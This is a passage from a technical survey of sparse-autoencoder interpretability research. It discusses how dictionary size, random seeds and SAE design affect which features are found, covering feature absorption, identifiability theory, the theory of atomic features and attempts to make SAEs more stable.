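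Leask and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Even the largest SAE used only about 44 features per token on average. The average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionary grew.

### Larger dictionaries add, split and merge features

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary, just as they have to choose the number of clusters. If a larger dictionary only added features to those in a smaller one, this choice would affect how many of the network's features they find, but not what those features are.

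Leask and colleagues moved features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed. Others made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller SAE already had a similar feature and adding the new one counted the same information twice. These features worked only as replacements for the similar ones.

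To sort features quickly, the researchers used the cosine similarity between feature directions. They counted a feature in the 1,536-feature GPT-2 SAE as new if its similarity to every feature in the 768-feature SAE was below 0.7, and 657 features qualified. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations for this phrase unusually badly.

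A larger dictionary often contains finer versions of the features in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked in the language model Gemma-2-2B for a feature that responds to tokens beginning with the letter L and found two, one for "l" and one for "L". They point out that treating these as one category or as two may be useful, depending on the purpose.

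Larger dictionaries can also merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. With nine features, an SAE can give every combination of colour and shape its own direction, so a blue square needs one active feature instead of two. In the four-animal example, giving each animal its own direction cuts the total loss from 0.62 to 0.59, even though the dictionary then has no feature for "sea" or "mammal".

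Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include science, famous people and German. Overall, its features accounted for 55% of the variance in the first SAE's directions, so much of what distinguishes the first SAE's features remains unexplained. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

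### A feature with a hole in it

Chanin and colleagues found a more misleading problem, which they call feature absorption. One Gemma feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and responded to most tokens that begin with S, but not to "short". A second feature responded to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, and its direction included a component of "starts with S".

The pressure towards few features explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. If both features are active on the word "short", their strengths add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so the general feature can stay off whenever the specific one is on. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss when one property always implies another. In an artificial test with four known properties,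 an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one property occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader property switched off whenever the narrower property was present.

They confirmed by ablation that the second feature supplied the first-letter information for "short". Setting it to zero reduced Gemma's preference for S as the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

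Absorption is a particular problem for finding network categories that people don't have, because it can produce features that look like these categories. One example is "starts with S, except for 'short'", which comes from the sparsity of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues could spot the exception because they had a labelled probe for first letters, but nobody has a probe for a category without a name.

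### The same data with different seeds

An SAE's training starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed these numbers but kept the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

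Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs with a larger k. It increased with longer training and was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones.

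Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were easy to describe. One responded to "the" and other common words in legal text. A clear description therefore doesn't indicate that a feature will reappear in another SAE, and any single SAE misses some understandable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE as one useful way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

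In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features. They then took one SAE and counted how many of the other 95 had a match for each of its features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the others had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the runs. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and also required the encoder directions to match.

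The type of SAE made a large difference on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU SAEs find more consistent features, but they reconstruct activations less accurately with the same number of active features. Reappearance alone doesn't show that a feature belongs to the network, because a mistake that one type of SAE always makes, such as absorption, will reappear too.

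Gerasimov and colleagues used a randomly initialised GPT-2 to check whether the architecture alone could produce stable features. The share of stable features was far lower than in the trained GPT-2, so most of the trained model's stability depends on what it has learned.

### What the unstable features have in common

To test how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from an SAE, replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features hurt prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the larger group of unstable features still had more activations in total. Unstable features tended to respond to pieces of words, capital letters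 or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and grammatical roles.

This is good evidence that the stable features carry most of the useful signal on average. It is weaker evidence about any single category, because a rare category can matter greatly for the few inputs that have it and still barely affect an average over all text.

Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but the part of activation space they occupy together does. For example, suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, -⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, -⅓) and (-⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, just with different axes.

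In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features described the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. They then made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs consistently found something close to the plane. The researchers say this mechanism is enough to produce instability, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

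A recurring subspace is weaker evidence than a recurring category because it shows where the network keeps some information but not which inputs the network groups together. GPT-2's unstable features also spread over a large region, with an effective dimension about 60% of the whole layer's.

Instability may be partly avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. More training alone didn't solve the problem, as about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A later section covers what theory can guarantee about recovering one correct dictionary.

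### Changing a feature without changing anything else

If removing a feature changes a network's output, the network may depend on the feature, or the experiment may have changed something else. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain how reconstruction error can confuse the result. An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. An experimenter who edits a feature and then puts the reconstruction into the network also removes everything that the SAE failed to capture. A cleaner edit adds only the difference that the feature makes:

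h' = h + D(z' - z)

where h is the original activation, D the dictionary, and z and z' the strengths before and after the edit. In the dolphin example, the ReLU SAE rebuilt (3, 0.2) as (2.9, 0.1). Removing "mammal" from the reconstruction gives (2.9, 0), which also weakens "sea". The cleaner edit gives (3, 0.1) and leaves "sea" alone. But half of the mammal signal is still there, because the SAE had underestimated it.

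An edit can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example from Makelov and co-workers. Suppose the first number in an activation indicates a category but later layers ignore it, while the second is always zero but would strongly affect the output if it changed. Input A is at (1, 0) and input B at (-1, 0). An experimenter tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) by giving A the value that B has along it, which moves A to (0, -1). The second number is no longer zero, so the output changes. The experiment seems to show that the network uses the diagonal direction, but on ordinary inputs neither number affects the output. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if a network has two copies of the same information, removing one may not change the output even though the network uses it.

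### Directions that read and directions that write

An intervention may also push along the wrong direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, point out that finding a concept in an activation and putting it there require two different directions. Their model of an activation x for a small patch of an image is

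x = αs + βd

where α is the strength of the concept, s is the direction that writes it, and βd is unrelated variation. A reading direction w recovers α if it ignores the unrelated variation (w·d = 0) and has the right scale (w·s = 1).

Let the writing direction s be (1, 0) and the direction of unrelated variation d be (1, 1). The reading direction w is then (1, -1), 45 degrees from s. With α = 2 and β = 3, the activation x is (5, 3), and w·x gives the correct concept strength of 2. If an experimenter adds w to x to strengthen the concept, the result is (6, 2), which corresponds to α = 4 and β = 2, so the unrelated variation has changed too. Adding s instead gives (6, 3), which raises α to 3 and leaves β at 3.

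A labelled probe supplies only a reading direction, so an experiment that pushes along it may measure the effect of several changes at once. An SAE has both kinds, with the encoder reading each feature and the decoder writing it, but it learns them by trying to rebuild activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead learn the pairs by clustering. Each reading direction acts as a detector, and training encourages each patch to activate only a few detectors. The writing direction then follows from how the activations vary with the detector's reading z = w·x:

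ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

This estimate can be wrong when concepts exclude one another. If patches with cars rarely contain trees, the estimated direction for "car" will also point away from "tree". The researchers reduce this problem by using only patches in which the detector finds the concept.

They also use the rest of the network to guide the search. They shift an activation to a point where every detector gives no clear yes or no, and adjust the directions to make the network's prediction there as uncertain as possible. This favours concepts that influence the output. It also assumes that the network's prediction will be uncertain when there is no clear evidence for any concept, which would not hold for a network that falls back on a default class.

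The method recovered both directions of every pair almost perfectly on artificial data with three known concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that, on real vision networks, the method's detectors often scored much better than matrix factorisation on measures of interpretability. Those measures compare detectors with image regions that people have labelled, so finding a network category that has no human name does not raise a detector's score.

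### Comparisons with labelled methods

Recent studies have mostly found that SAEs do no better than simpler methods that use labels. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison on eight text-classification tasks. A labelled probe trained on SAE feature strengths averaged 92.21% accuracy, exactly the same as a probe trained on the raw activations. Chanin and colleagues had found that no single SAE feature detected a first letter as well as a labelled probe did.

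The gap was larger for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction computed from differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) try to improve on SAEs, still without labels. They subtract the activations of randomly paired inputs and cluster the differences. Each cluster's centre becomes a direction, and one input can vary along many of these directions. For the four animals, dolphin minus shark and cow minus lizard both give (0, 0.4), and every sea animal minus every land animal gives 6 in the first position. Splitting these six differences into two clusters recovers both the "mammal"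 direction and the "sea" direction. Ordinary clustering of the animals themselves found only one of the two distinctions at a time.

Cornet and colleagues tested the method on image, text and audio networks, scoring each method by how well its single best direction predicted each human-labelled attribute. On 13 of 20 tasks, their directions did better than those of every other method tested that didn't use labels, including several kinds of SAE. For ImageNet classes in the vision network DINOv2, their error score was 0.0055, compared with 0.0096 for a TopK SAE and 0.0044 for a method that uses labels. Their directions were also more consistent across random seeds on ImageNet, with a correlation between runs of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the TopK SAE. On several other datasets, ReLU SAEs were equally or more consistent but predicted the attributes less well.

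All of these comparisons measure how well a method finds or changes something that people have already named. Labelled methods are designed for that task, so a tie there doesn't make SAEs useless for finding unnamed categories. Lamsiyah and colleagues also accept that a reusable set of features can support exploration beyond a fixed prediction task. But researchers can measure what a dictionary misses only on known categories, and the first-letter results show that it can miss part of a category that the network is known to use.

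### Networks with places for unnamed concepts

The methods described so far look for features in a trained network. Some researchers instead build a network that must compute its answers using only a limited set of concepts, which are determined by training.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, did this for image classification with a design they call LCBM. It adds a set of concept slots to a vision network that others have already trained. For each image, slot j produces a list of numbers cⱼ and compares it with a learned reference list tⱼ. The probability that the concept is present is

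πⱼ = σ(cⱼ·tⱼ)

and the slot switches on or off at random with that probability. The score for class i is the sum of wᵢⱼ over the slots that are on, where the weight wᵢⱼ depends on cⱼ. One picture of a dark-eyed junco, a small bird, activated slots that seemed to stand for eyes and beak, for wings and for tree trunks.

Training rewards the network for choosing the right class and for rebuilding the image from its active slots. It also sets a target for how often each slot should be on, such as 20% of images. De Santis and colleagues apply this target to a slot's average probability of being on over a batch of images, so the slot can be almost certainly on for a fifth of them and off for the rest. Applying the target to each image separately would push every slot towards a 20% probability on all of them.

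LCBM was the most accurate of the concept-based networks compared and came close to an ordinary network, even with 30 slots for a dataset with 200 classes. The paper also reports that 72 people found LCBM's concepts easier to interpret than those of other methods. The accuracy figures are averages over three random seeds, but consistent accuracy across seeds doesn't show that the slots represented the same concepts in each run.

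LCBM uses its concepts by design, because its class scores are sums over the slots. But a slot passes on more than its on/off state. De Santis and colleagues explain that the list for a "vehicle" slot could also carry colour and size, which can change the weights, so the slot's name describes only part of what it contributes. LCBM also builds its slots on top of a pretrained network and does not examine that network's own categories.

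Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. According to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model divides its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts learned with supervision, about 100,000 learned without it, and a remainder. The company interprets a concept by looking at the tokens its direction promotes most strongly. It reports unsupervised concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typing errors, and numbers written as words.

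Guide Labs found the unsupervised concepts less coherent than the supervised ones, with typical scores of 0.20 to 0.30 versus 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale computed from the model's representations. But a language model rated both groups similarly clear and useful based on their top tokens. These results come from Guide Labs' own report on a single trained model, so they can't show whether a second training run would produce the same 100,000 concepts.

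Human categories also influence Steerling-8B more directly than they influence an SAE. The 33,000 supervised concepts are part of the same model as the unsupervised ones and may affect what is left for those to represent. The remainder carries whatever neither group captures, so it could contain further categories.

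## What theory says can be recovered without labels

When Paulo and Belrose retrained a dictionary of features for a large language model and changed only the random seed, most of the features changed too. Either training often fails to find the one correct dictionary, or many dictionaries fit the model's activations equally well. A problem is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. If a network's features aren't identifiable, better training won't show which ones are right.

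In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a weaker definition. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs with unlimited data would give almost the same directions, and almost the same feature strengths on every input, ignoring the features' order and signs. Researchers can test this by comparing runs, even though they can't compare a real network's features with the true ones. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the one correct dictionary, but runs that agree may both be wrong in the same way.

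### Rotating the hidden factors

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and two hidden factors determine them. Size moves the activation along (1, 0), and brightness moves it along (0, 1). A researcher who sees only the activations could propose two different factors, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (-0.8, 0.6). These are the original directions turned by 53 degrees. If the amounts of the factors turn by the same angle the other way, the activations stay the same:

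| Input | Activation | Size, brightness | Rotated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | (5, 0) | 5, 0 | 3, -4 |
| bright | (0, 5) | 0, 5 | 4, 3 |
| large and bright | (5, 5) | 5, 5 | 7, -1 |

For the large input, the new description gives 3 × (0.6, 0.8) - 4 × (-0.8, 0.6) = (5, 0). In general, if A holds the directions and s the amounts, then for any rotation R

x = As = (AR⁻¹)(Rs)

If size and brightness vary independently, each along a bell curve of the same width, the activations form a round cloud. Rotating the axes gives two combinations of size and brightness that also vary independently along bell curves of that width, so more data can't distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. Principal component analysis doesn't help, because a round cloud has no direction of greatest variance.

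Other distributions seem to avoid this problem. If both factors are spread evenly from -1 to 1, the activations fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees produces factors that depend on each other, since the first reaches its maximum only at a corner of the square, where the second is zero. A method that looks for independent factors would therefore reject the turned axes.

This works only if the factors combine by addition. If the network can combine them in any way, a researcher can stretch the scale of each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching. The new factors are as independent and evenly spread as the originals, but each mixes size with brightness. Some other network would produce exactly the same activations from these new factors.

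Nelson and colleagues compare the instability of SAEs to this kind of failure in disentangled representation learning, which tries to make each number in a representation track one factor of the data. They cite Locatello and colleagues' *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). The stretching argument shows that independence alone can't identify the factors. Further assumptions or a few labels might still make that possible, and a network may still have categories of its own.

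### How sparsity helps

Sparsity is one such assumption. In the table above, describing the large input or the bright input takes only one of the original factors, but describing any input takes both rotated factors. A method that penalizes using more factors per input will therefore recover size and brightness.

With more features, their directions can be found from where planes cross. Suppose a layer has three features with directions a, b and c, and each input activates two of them. Inputs with a and b lie in one plane, and inputs with a and c lie in another. The two planes cross along the direction a. Finding this direction requires enough inputs to locate the planes, but no labels.

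The same argument shows why features that always occur together can't be separated. If each input activates a, b and one other feature, every set of inputs spans both a and b. The sets therefore share a plane instead of a line, and any two different directions in that plane can describe it. If the amounts of a and b also keep a fixed ratio, say 3 to 4, a single direction between them can represent both, and a sparse method favors that merged feature.

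The network may still treat the two features differently. For example, a later layer's output could depend on a but not on b. An experimenter could test this by changing only a, but that would create an activation that no ordinary input produces. This is the weakness of interventions described in the first section.

Even a fixed dictionary may allow several descriptions of one activation. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and two directions between them, such as (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the sum of the first pair, or about 2.24 times the sum of the second. Both descriptions use two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly. Two SAEs could therefore learn identical directions and still represent the same input with different active features, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to find the network's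 own categories.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what would follow if a language model did have one correct dictionary. Their postulate is that the activation for any input x has the form

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + ... + z_M(x)a_M

The aᵢ are directions, called atoms, and zᵢ(x) is the nonnegative strength of atom i on input x. The number of atoms, M, can be far larger than the number of entries in the activation, but at most K atoms are active on any one input.

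The postulate also requires that small groups of atoms never come close to cancelling out. For some fixed γ above zero,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

must hold for every list of amounts v with at most 2K entries that aren't zero. Two descriptions with K atoms each can differ in at most 2K places. If they gave the same activation, their difference would give zero, and the condition allows that only if the descriptions are identical. This rules out the four crowded directions in the example from Nelson and colleagues. It also rules out the dictionary used earlier for the four animals, in which equal amounts of "sea" (1, 0) and "land" (-1, 0) add up to nothing.

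By the first theorem, if the postulate holds, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features per input, and no other dictionary of the same size can do it with K. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features for some input. With 1,000 atoms and K = 2, for example, a dictionary of 999 features would sometimes need at least four. The proof finds atoms by intersecting the spaces that different groups of atoms span, as with the crossing planes above, and handles smaller dictionaries with a counting argument.

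The theorem requires every possible set of K atoms to occur together, in amounts that vary freely. When K is 2, every pair of atoms has to appear in infinitely many ratios. Categories that exclude each other break this condition, as atoms for "the text is a single word" and "the text is longer than a page" would if a model had them. A category that contains another also breaks it, because the narrower atom never occurs without the broader one.

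### What a small dictionary finds

Nobody knows M for a real model, and any SAE is probably too small. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Its conditions are that

- every input has exactly K active atoms
- whenever one atom is active, any other atom has at least some fixed chance of being inactive
- the strengths of active atoms vary over their whole range, without gaps

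Suppose that an SAE with m features uses K of them at a time and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It then recovers every atom whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms after the m most common)

for some constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, the total on the right shrinks, so the list of guaranteed atoms gets longer, starting from the most common.

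Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort when describing the two together, but describing a tree alone would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Using separate words for the tree and the sidewalk takes no more effort across both cases.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the total for all atoms after the first m is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to about √(m/C). Even if C were only 1, the guarantee for a dictionary of 10,000 features (m = 10,000) would cover only the 100 most common atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

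A third theorem covers families in which one of two "child" atoms always accompanies a "parent", as "dog" or "cat" might accompany "pet". It guarantees features that are active on the right inputs, but not the right directions. This is because

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ - λa₁)

for any λ. If "pet" has strength 2 and "dog" has strength 1, then with λ = 1 the "pet" feature has strength 3 and the "dog" direction loses one unit of "pet". The total is unchanged, and so is the list of inputs on which each feature is active.

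With λ = -1, the parent's strength becomes z₁ - z₂, which is zero whenever the two strengths are equal. This is the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, where "starts with S" switched off for "short". The third theorem's assumption that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent rules this out, because z₁ - z₂ would then be negative, which isn't allowed. Whether a real SAE keeps its general features may depend on how the strengths vary, and nobody has measured this for the underlying atoms.

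### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which search engines use to find texts with similar meanings. The researchers embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages, then trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

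The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. The researchers paired features one to one and, like Paulo and Belrose, required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Chance can't explain these matches, because random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. Matching features by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

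The theory also implies that common features should persist more often than rare ones. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, when a feature that persisted was paired at random with one that didn't, the one that persisted was more common 80% to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. These figures support the theory more directly than the 70% does, because the theorem doesn't predict any particular percentage.

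The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share features. Peng and colleagues made five collections of texts, including one from Wikipedia-based datasets and one from datasets not based on Wikipedia, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on each. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of collections. The match rate for principal components was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

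Both comparisons make the dictionaries look somewhat better than they should. One of the five collections contains all the others, and only two of the ten pairs have no dataset in common. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because when two directions have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can turn them freely within their plane, as in the rotation example. A harder test would train SAEs on artificial Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as the embeddings. This data would contain no atoms, so any features the SAEs shared would come from the method.

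The third prediction is that a large enough dictionary will contain both broad categories and the narrower ones inside them. To test it, the researchers used three kinds of human categories: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. They searched each dictionary for the single feature that best picked out each category, then scored that feature on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

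This test has the usual limits of labelled data. The researchers could detect continents reliably only when they embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in" rather than city names. A larger dictionary also contains more candidates for each category, so some improvement would be likely under other theories too.

A more surprising version of the prediction is that a broad feature can vanish as a dictionary grows and later return. Peng and colleagues found this for words beginning with "a" in Gemini. The table shows how often the best "a" feature responded to words with four different beginnings:

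| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain this with "molecules", which are learned directions that mix several atoms. If a dictionary has only one feature for pets, it learns a general pet feature. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single feature responds to all pets. With three, it can learn the pet, dog and cat atoms separately.

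But the larger dictionaries also used 128 features at a time, while those with 4,096 features or fewer used 32. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The result therefore shows that allowing too few active features can hide a broad category, but not that enlarging the dictionary brings a lost category back.

Like absorption, molecules can produce features that look like categories people don't have. One feature in Gemini's 4,096-feature dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and rotations in geometry. In the 131,072-feature dictionary, these meanings activated different features, so the smaller dictionary's size probably caused the mixture. However, Peng and colleagues used the largest dictionary's features as stand-ins for atoms, and those could be mixtures too.

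### Why one study found 70% and another 30%

The 70% and the 30% answer different questions. Peng and colleagues compared a dictionary of 4,096 features with larger ones, while the 30% from Paulo and Belrose comes from two dictionaries of 131,000 features that differed only in their seeds. Peng and colleagues also trained some of their Gemini dictionaries again with a new seed, which allows a closer comparison:

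| Dictionary size | Matched with another seed | Matched in all larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At about 33,000 features, the overlap between seeds is 54.5%, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for a dictionary of that size on Pythia 160M. Both studies also found less overlap in larger dictionaries, so much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in dictionary size.

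As SAEs grow, the number of matching features rises but their share falls. The recovery principle leads us to expect this, because a larger dictionary should add reliable common features along with many rare, less reliable ones. Paulo and Belrose read the falling share as a sign that larger SAEs diverge more. That share matters for deciding whether to trust a feature picked at random, but anyone who wants a long list of reliable features will care about the number.

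Agreement between seeds isn't enough to identify atoms. In the smallest dictionary, at least 167 of the 512 features matched a feature from another seed but were missing from one or more of the larger dictionaries. A small dictionary apparently learns many of the same mixtures with each seed.

The remaining gap between 54.5% and 42% has several possible causes. Paulo and Belrose studied the output of part of one layer, which changes with every token, whereas an embedding summarises a finished text. Training length may also contribute, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap. They trained on eight billion tokens, while Peng and colleagues made about 23 training passes over their embeddings.

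Peng and colleagues also used a looser matching rule that ignored encoder directions. The difference may not matter much, since Paulo and Belrose report that when the encoder and decoder directions matched different partners, the similarity was usually low.

Feature frequency may be a better place to look for a real conflict with the atomic theory. In Pythia, the most common features recurred under all the other seeds and the rarest under none, as the theory predicts. But Paulo and Belrose also found many features that appeared under only one seed yet were more common than features that every seed shared. These could still fit the theory if they are mixtures, or if they result from using the wrong number of active features.

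The theory is hard to refute because M and K are unknown, so almost any feature that fails to match could be a molecule. A more decisive experiment would vary the dictionary size, the seed and the number of active features independently on one layer of an ordinary language model, with the same matching rule throughout. If the theory is right, most features that survive a change of seed in large dictionaries should also survive an increase in size, and their number should keep growing. If the number levelled off, or if the two groups of features overlapped little, small dictionaries would be a less likely explanation for the instability. Peng and colleagues suggest studying the internal layers of language models next.

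### Features that are not single directions

All these results assume that a category corresponds to a direction, and an SAE's design adds further assumptions, as Hindupur and colleagues argued. A ReLU feature, like a linear probe, responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If cold, mild and hot sit at -1, 0 and 1 along a line, no single ReLU feature can respond to "mild" alone.

The TopK SAEs of Peng and colleagues have a different limitation. Two groups of inputs that lay in the same direction from a fixed centre, but at different distances, would activate exactly the same features. Each SAE subtracts this centre from the activation, then ranks the features without adding offsets, so doubling an activation's distance from the centre doubles every feature's strength and leaves the ranking unchanged.

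A continuous circle is harder to handle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported one for the weekdays, though Gupta and colleagues disputed it. An SAE that uses one feature at a time would have to divide the circle into arcs, and eight evenly spaced directions would capture about 95% of the variance wherever the first one was placed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that shapes like this may be one reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

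The matching rule could hide this. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. If two SAEs each place four evenly spaced directions around the same circle, but at different angles, every direction in the first set lies within 45 degrees of one in the second. All four would count as shared, even though the SAEs grouped the inputs differently.

Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes are compatible with atoms. Two features at right angles, with strengths cos θ and sin θ, trace a quarter circle as θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, although each feature is a straight direction. The researchers report that small sets of features reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and of colour codes in their models.

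Their theorems support this less than the examples do. The recovery principle requires the strengths of active atoms to vary over their whole range in every combination, but on a curve one strength determines the other. The postulate also excludes some shapes. If two inputs had exactly opposite activations, adding their descriptions would give a combination of at most 2K atoms that cancels out, which the postulate forbids. A circle centred on zero contains such opposite points, so it can't fit the theory. A circle centred elsewhere might, but a list of its atoms wouldn't reveal that they formed a circle.

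### An attempted repair

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more stable with three changes. SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because strengths can't be negative. The first change keeps the k strengths furthest from zero, positive or negative, so that one direction can serve for both "sea" and "land". The second adds a penalty that pushes directions towards right angles if they are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its output five times.

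They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both reconstruct almost every activation well and their directions satisfy a version of the no-cancelling condition. This version can be measured because it applies only to combinations of features that occur in the data. As in the work of Peng and colleagues, features must occur in varied combinations, so the theorem doesn't cover two features that are always active together. When Nelson and colleagues later rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it, they found that one assumption was too weak. The corrected assumption requires the strengths of active features to spread over a region with some volume, which again excludes strengths tied together along a curve.

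To test the changes, they trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, using different seeds. They used artificial data from a known dictionary and activations from two real networks, the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. After matching the directions, they divided the number of active features that two SAEs had in common by the number active in either. A score of 1 means that both SAEs always used the same features:

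| Changes to the SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| negative strengths and penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| all three | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The complete repair worked almost perfectly on the artificial data but did worse than no repair on both real networks. For Pythia, two ordinary SAEs agreed on roughly 23 of the 40 active features for a typical token (a score of 0.40). Allowing negative strengths raised the agreement to about 31 features.

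The directions looked more stable than the active features. When nothing was changed, matched directions in Pythia had an average similarity of 0.81. Studies that compare only directions, including most of the seed and size experiments, may therefore overstate how consistently SAEs group inputs.

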